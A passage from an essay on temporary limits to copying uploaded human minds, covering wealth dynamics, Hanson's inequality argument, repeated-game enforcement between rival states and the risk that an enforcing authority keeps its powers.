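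Bostrom also suggests postponing wide-ranging space settlement until a singleton has the technology to keep itself stable. The singleton would then have to enforce a ban on launches as well as a limit on copying, and a single successful launch might defeat the ban. Writers also disagree about whether waiting would do harm. Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, argues in Nautilus that spreading through space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's picture of a violent universe largely flawed and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

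### What a temporary limit would leave behind

A limit that lasted only fifty years could still affect what came afterwards. Assadi says competition may change what people value, so even if they later stop competing and choose their future, their choice will reflect those changes. A temporary limit during the first decades of uploading could let people with roughly today's values make that choice.

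A temporary limit could also change who was rich when copying began, but that advantage might not last. Suppose the limit's supporters owned 99 percent of all wealth when it ended, and free copiers' wealth then grew 5 percentage points a year faster. The copiers would own half after about 92 years. In a mature upload economy that doubled every 14 months, they would need less than nine years. The supporters could keep their position only if they copied just as fast or if something else protected them, such as a constitution that outlasted the limit.

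Despite these possible benefits, Hanson warns that delay would make the transition more sudden and unequal. It would be more unequal because cheap hardware would let even the first uploads run very fast and gain far more experience than later ones. Employers would also prefer workers who had already proved themselves. He imagines billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads filling almost every kind of job. By contrast, he thinks a delay would probably make the arrival of nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have time to catch up.

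His argument about inequality applies mainly to a ban on uploading. A limit that allowed scanning but restricted copying would give thousands of people time to upload and gain experience, so the first few dozen would have less of an advantage when the limit ended. The change would still be nearly as sudden, because cheap hardware would already be available. A government could make it more gradual by raising the limit in stages. If it doubled the number of lawyers every year, from 1,000 to the 278,000 that hardware at 1 a day would support, this would take about eight years, and wages would fall by 29 percent each year instead of collapsing within weeks.

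Rival states would have particular trouble with a fixed end date. In the final year, neither has any reason to keep to the limit, because the other can no longer punish it by ending the agreement. Both can foresee this, so the threat also stops working in the year before, and so on back to the beginning. People do not usually follow this reasoning all the way. When Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had students play a series of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in 1986, experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end of each game, but they defected earlier as they played more games.

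States could avoid some of this trouble by leaving the end date uncertain. In the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a 10 percent chance each year that the agreement will expire raises the lowest discount factor that can sustain cooperation only from 0.50 to 0.56. A single authority that relied on fines instead of mutual retaliation could keep the limit in force until the last day.

But that authority might not want to give up its powers. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a companion essay by MacAskill for Forethought, covers explicitly temporary commitments, and a limit on copying could be one. An authority set up to enforce it for thirty years would have a staff of trained inspectors, a register of every large computer and the power to shut any of those computers down. In MacAskill's example of escape velocity, a government that is secure for ten years can use that time to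 secure the next twenty.
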